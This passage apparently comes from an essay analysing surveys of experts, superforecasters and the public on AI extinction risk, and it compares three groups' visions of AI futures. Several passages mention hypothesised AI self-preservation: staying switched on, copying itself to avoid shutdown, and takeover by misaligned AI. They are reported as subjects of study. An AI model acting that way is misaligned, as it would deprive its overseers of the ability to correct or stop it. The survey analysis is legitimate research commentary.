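Field found two clusters of opinion among experts. Some saw AI as a tool that people could always switch off, and tended to say that others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. Others expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The clusters overlapped on some points. For example, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also thought such risks were overstated.

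Before asking for these opinions, Field asked how well respondents knew certain ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AIs with very different goals would adopt the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of it or knew only the name. Another was scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew that idea fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

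Field suggests that some people are sceptical because they don't know the research, not because they reject it. That may be true, but people who were already worried also had more reason to read about AI safety. Taking a job in AI safety may also teach people the vocabulary and surround them with worried colleagues. Field recruited most of his safety researchers through the fellowship he was working on, and the averages he gives for them fit a group of only seven. They were far less likely than academics to call the risks overstated, and a few such people could produce part of the pattern.

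The overall correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

In an experiment within the same survey, Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts and measured their opinions before and after. Two were extracts from Bill Joy's essay of 2000 and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, so the experiment is a rare test of whether reading a scenario author changes an expert's mind. The other two were a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. Concern rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance, and Aschenbrenner's dramatic story had about the same effect as the magazine article. A participant complained that one of the texts extrapolated from trends as Ray Kurzweil had.

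Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 readers per text, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants also spent only five minutes with an extract, which is very different from years of reading. The experiment still counts against the idea that experts are sceptical only because nobody has shown them a good argument.

### Forecasters

The widest gap is between AI safety specialists and superforecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk generally. Participants earned rewards for persuasive arguments, but neither side persuaded the other much.

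In July 2023 Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never met the arguments before and that a few months of debate on a dozen topics was too little. The institute had already held a second discussion, on AI alone, that April and May, and its results count somewhat against his explanation. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI took part for eight weeks. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

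The two groups hardly changed their estimates. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned people who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI had begun to get attention from politicians and the public, so some of that fall had nothing to do with the sceptics.

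The two groups also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together. One of the best they found was testers discovering an AI able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this had happened would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

The two groups had similar long-run expectations. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people at almost all economically useful thinking by 2100. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the probability at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. A sceptic's story would probably leave people in charge if it ended in 2100, but might not if it continued for another four centuries.

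The organisers picked these 22 people because they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism suggested the concerned participants, so the gap between the groups is weak evidence of how many people hold either view.

The institute has since set up a regular panel of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median AGI arrival year of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100. That is about 15 years later than the safety leaders' date. Part of the difference may come from the definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation.

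A few weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median expert gave a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030.

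| Group and date | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Published AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
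| Expert panel, 2026 | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The rows use different endpoints, so disagreement isn't the only reason for the gaps between them. A takeover that left everyone alive would count in the first three rows but not the others. Even so, safety leaders' estimate for a similar outcome was two and a half times the researchers' most recent median, although the researchers' question set no time limit.

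The panel's early reports also contained a mistake that made some results hard to interpret. The institute asked experts what share of the panel would later say that AI had progressed rapidly by 2030, and the average answer was 23%. It first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone certain that progress would not be rapid could still answer 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to say it had been. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now gives the question's original wording, after a blogger called titotal complained.

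Superforecasters usually give lower estimates of AI risk than experts do, but they gave a higher one for smaller disasters. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. This suggests that superforecasters' doubts are about whether an AI disaster would lead to the end of humanity.

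*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) seems to show much more alarm. Its 272 international experts judged that, without new safeguards, 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, for example over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

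The panel's figures imply a chance closer to 16% by 2031. Its experts put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62%, and the chance that it would come by 2031, if it happened at all, at one in four. The risks aren't independent, and some, such as inequality and environmental harm, may do their damage gradually instead of in one event. The experts may also have overestimated the probability of each risk because they rated the risks separately, as Philip Tetlock's experts did with their detailed scenarios for Canada.

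### The public, by country, sex and occupation

In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% answered "somewhat" or "very" likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about a much smaller AI disaster, one that killed 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2050, they gave it only a 35% chance. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the extinction question had no deadline and "somewhat likely" can mean almost anything, but they suggest that polls of this kind measure people's mood better than the probability they assign. In the 2022 tournament, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on whether the question included examples of very unlikely events.

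Survey results also depend on who turns up. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of a Harvard audience to a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey. Before the event, their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16% for AI researchers in 2023 and 34% for the safety leaders. The organisers had changed the wording slightly, but the most likely explanation for the difference is that worried people go to talks about AI risk. Their worry probably also leads them to write more scenarios.

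Attitudes to AI vary widely between countries. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea. Pew did not include China, but the polling company Ipsos did in 2024 and found that 83% of respondents there thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos's Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country's population, which probably widens the gap. In all three AI Impacts surveys from 2016 to 2023, AI researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform humans significantly sooner than those who took it in North America.

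Pew also compared American AI experts with the public in 2024 and found that 56% of the experts, but only 17% of adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women did. Most known scenario authors are men, so if sex were the main influence on endings, we would expect theirs to be unusually cheerful. Their stories are gloomy, so some other influence must outweigh sex.

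National security specialists are missing from the list of authors, but the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 of them, including officials and military planners, for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). Most expected AGI-like systems within a few years, according to the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. Its *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% thought the chance of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed the level at which they would stop pushing for American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute supported the project, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. Still, these answers resemble *AI 2027* much more than they resemble the views of a profession that has never thought about the subject.

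Polls by campaigning organisations need to be read more cautiously. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* quotes the AI Policy Institute's finding that 83% of Americans want to regulate or slow AI development. That figure would include both people who want a modest law on chatbots and people who want a worldwide halt.

### Would other people write other endings?

The first part of the answer has to come from what other people write, although surveys can show that their beliefs differ. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three texts by people with very different views of AI. The first is MIRI's account of why superintelligence is dangerous. The second is the 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" by the technology investor Marc Andreessen, whom they treat as a representative of accelerationism, the view that society should develop technology as fast as possible. The third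 is the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm AI does to marginalised groups today.

They examined each text's vision of the future, its views of society and science, and how much it leaves for people to decide.

| Text | The future without its remedy | What people should do | The future it hopes for |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Superintelligence disempowers or kills everyone | Agree worldwide to halt or strictly limit development | Humanity survives |
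| Andreessen | Fear and regulation cause stagnation | Leave markets and inventors free | Growth and abundance without limit |
| DAIR | AI deepens existing inequality | Let affected communities decide what to build, and refuse harmful systems | Technology serves marginalised people |

Extinction appears in only one of the three, and they disagree about what a bad ending is as well as how likely it is. Andreessen's bad ending is a world with too little technology, while DAIR's is one in which AI works as its owners want and the people who already have least lose more. Someone at DAIR could therefore write a very dark scenario while giving extinction a probability close to zero.

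Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts treat the future as more or less settled unless people adopt the recommended remedy, and that this makes other policies harder to imagine. "Settled" is a little strong, since nearly every warning predicts harm unless somebody acts. But the texts do leave out the many futures in which people respond partially and late, as they usually do. Three texts also can't represent three movements. Because none of them tells events in order, the comparison shows what kinds of future each group cares about but not how its members would end a scenario.

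An earlier study that Oldenburg and Papyshev cite offers some similar evidence about countries. It compared AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, but they described different political and economic futures. Oldenburg and Papyshev add that Chinese policy links AI to national planning and social stability, Brazilian policy to economic modernisation, and Russian policy to independence from Western platforms. Government strategies are poor evidence of what novelists in these countries would write, but they do show that there are alternatives to the race between two superpowers at the centre of so many American scenarios.

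People from many regions wrote AI futures for the 2022 worldbuilding contest, but its rules fixed the ending, so their entries don't show which endings they would have chosen.

Beyond that, we have to infer from surveys. Suppose everyone wrote the ending they thought most likely. About a quarter of the safety leaders gave catastrophe 50% or more, so about a quarter of their stories would end in one. Among AI researchers in 2024, the share would be below 26%, since only 26% put the risk at 25% or more. Most stories from both groups would end without a catastrophe, and replacing safety leaders with ordinary AI researchers would change fewer endings than the gap between their medians suggests. Real stories end in catastrophe more often, probably because many authors write to warn people and the most worried people are the most likely to write.

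If people outside the author pool wrote the scenarios, the subjects might change more than the share of happy endings. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 which of 11 dangers deserved substantial or extreme concern, 86% chose the spread of false information, 73% rulers who use AI to control their people, and 71% growing inequality. A catastrophe from a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh when the dangers were ranked by extreme concern. Even the safety leaders seem to want different stories from the ones their field mostly produces. Of the 59, 43 wanted more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power, while the group on average leaned slightly towards putting less into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI.

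An experiment could replace some of this guesswork. Researchers could give people from several professions and countries the same starting point, let them choose any ending, and ask for their p(doom) separately. If 25% of one group and 10% of another wrote catastrophic endings, the researchers would need about 100 stories from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Collecting that many is feasible if each story takes an afternoon to write, but not if each is on the scale of *AI 2027*.
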